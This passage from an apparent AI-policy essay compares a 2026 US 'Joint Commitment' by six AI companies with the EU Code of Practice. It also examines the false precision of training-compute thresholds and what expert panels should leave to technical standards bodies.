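The US government reached its own agreement with developers without appointing a panel. In August 2026, White House officials met the large AI companies to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document with four promises. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House also called it an accord on "super intelligence".

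In an AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and work with an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord.

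The table compares the promise on outside audits with the EU's commitment on incidents.

| Question | EU Code: incident reports | Joint Commitment: outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Six companies, by their own promise |
| What triggers the duty? | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of an incident | Training and deploying frontier models, which the text does not define |
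| What must they do? | Report a fixed list of facts | Have an auditor assess whether controls work as intended |
| By when? | 2 to 15 days, then regular updates | No date |
| What evidence shows compliance? | The reports, plus records kept for five years | Reports to a committee of the board |
| Who checks? | The AI Office | An auditor that the company chooses |
| What follows a breach? | Possible fines under the AI Act | Nothing in the text |

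The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described it as morally binding. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, welcomed its flexibility but asked who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what would happen if a new developer declined to join. As a possible penalty, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. However, the Cato Institute notes that nothing limits how the government might use such a power.

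Even a determined regulator would find the Joint Commitment's promise of independent audits hard to enforce, because it sets no date for the first audit and doesn't define "independent". Without a date, a company can always say it is still choosing an auditor. Without a definition, the commitment would apparently allow an auditor that earns most of its income from the developer it audits, whereas the EU Code requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the company.

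The lack of a panel only partly explains why the text was so loose. Six rival companies and a president had to sign the same two pages, and any of them could have refused because of a demanding clause. The EU's chairs could reject a company's comments because the AI Act would bind that company whether or not it signed. A panel without a law to back it might have written something just as loose.

The Joint Commitment also has a few advantages. Meta signed it, though it had stayed out of the EU Code, and all six companies accepted outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. It could also lead to firmer requirements, since its text allows that laws may follow. Companies had similarly intended their promises under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) to last until regulation covered the same issues, but three years later American developers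 were signing voluntary promises again.

### False precision and computing thresholds

A rule can answer all seven questions and still be a bad rule. Readers often assume that an exact number was measured, even when the panel guessed it. The 14-day rule for embryos avoided this problem because Warnock openly called the number partly arbitrary. AI panels should be equally frank, especially about computing-power thresholds, the best-known numbers in AI regulation.

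A common approximation for the computing used to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^25.

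Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26, and California later used the same figure. Nobody discovered that danger begins at either number, and if they marked a real boundary, they would not differ by a factor of ten.

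The thresholds are only a first screen for choosing which companies must look for danger. Treating a model just below a threshold as safe assumes more precision than the thresholds have.

Thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, it falls to a tenth after about 3.3 years. A model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California passed its law, would need only 10^25 by early 2029, and the threshold would not cover it. If the requirement halved every eight months, the tenfold drop would take just over two years.

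At the same time, companies keep buying more computing power, so more of them exceed the threshold with models that are no longer among the most capable. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones in the same year.

Supporters of thresholds reply that a law can fix a procedure for changing the number. Bommasani and colleagues advised governments to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating its value. Lawmakers have tried several ways of doing this:

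- California has a state department review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.
- The EU allows the European Commission to amend the threshold without a new Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.
- Biden's order told the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the procedure went with it.

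The EU's version is the strongest of these because officials can correct a mistake in either direction. It also gives them more discretion, which companies will lobby them to use, and makes the law harder to predict. A procedure for updating must also pass the seven-part test. "The department shall keep the threshold under review" sets no deadline, requires no evidence and has no consequence if the department does nothing. A better clause would require a decision by a fixed date each year, with published reasons for keeping or changing the number.

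Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. As downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more models without any change to the text. The rule is sensible because there is little point in guarding a model when thieves can download a better one. But applying it requires somebody to compare the two models, which is much harder than counting operations, and the models may be good at different things.

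Panels can also avoid false precision by accepting a range or a description in words. The EU's chairs let companies express a risk as a probability and a cost in euros, or as "moderate" or "critical". Words are harder to compare across companies, and a developer may choose one that understates the risk. But an invented probability, such as 0.3 per cent, would be no more informative, and some readers would trust it more.

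### What to leave to standards bodies

Many engineers would say that panels should stick to principles and leave the details to technical standards bodies. These bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring specialists together to agree on methods and revise them for years. An expert panel usually dissolves after it reports, so if it specifies a test for hacking skill and a new model makes the test useless two months later, nobody may be left to correct it.

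Standards bodies also work slowly. The European bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, which the AI Act regulates separately from frontier models. If the EU had relied on the same process for frontier models, developers might have had no detailed guidance when their duties began in August 2025. Instead, the Act lets developers rely on the Code until a European standard replaces it, and the Code lets them use international standards where these cover the same topics.

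Another difficulty is that a large developer can pay several engineers to attend technical meetings for years, while a consumer group may struggle to send one person. This imbalance matters because a technical detail can involve a decision about risk, such as whether a safeguard must survive 1,000 attacks or 100,000. The Joint Commitment gives developers the most influence, because it leaves the companies themselves to meet and agree on standards.

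When a panel offers only principles, it has little control over whether legislators keep the demanding parts. California's legislators, for example, dropped outside evaluation. If the state's working group had specified who should evaluate the models and by what date, legislators could still have refused, but the omission would have been easier to see.

The seven questions suggest a way to divide the work between panels and standards bodies. A panel can usually propose who is bound, when they must act, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach, because those answers depend mainly on decisions that legislators can accept or change. California's proposed 48-hour deadline for incident reports is one example. A standards body is better placed to choose test methods and record formats. Its members should include people not employed by developers, and the government should pay for those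 who could not otherwise attend.

The panel should also recommend what happens if the standards body is late. For instance, it could propose that developers publish their own test methods until a common one exists, and that an outside tester repeat a sample of the results. Scores would be hard to compare because the methods would differ. But the standards body would have real methods to examine, and no developer could use the missing standard as a reason to publish nothing.
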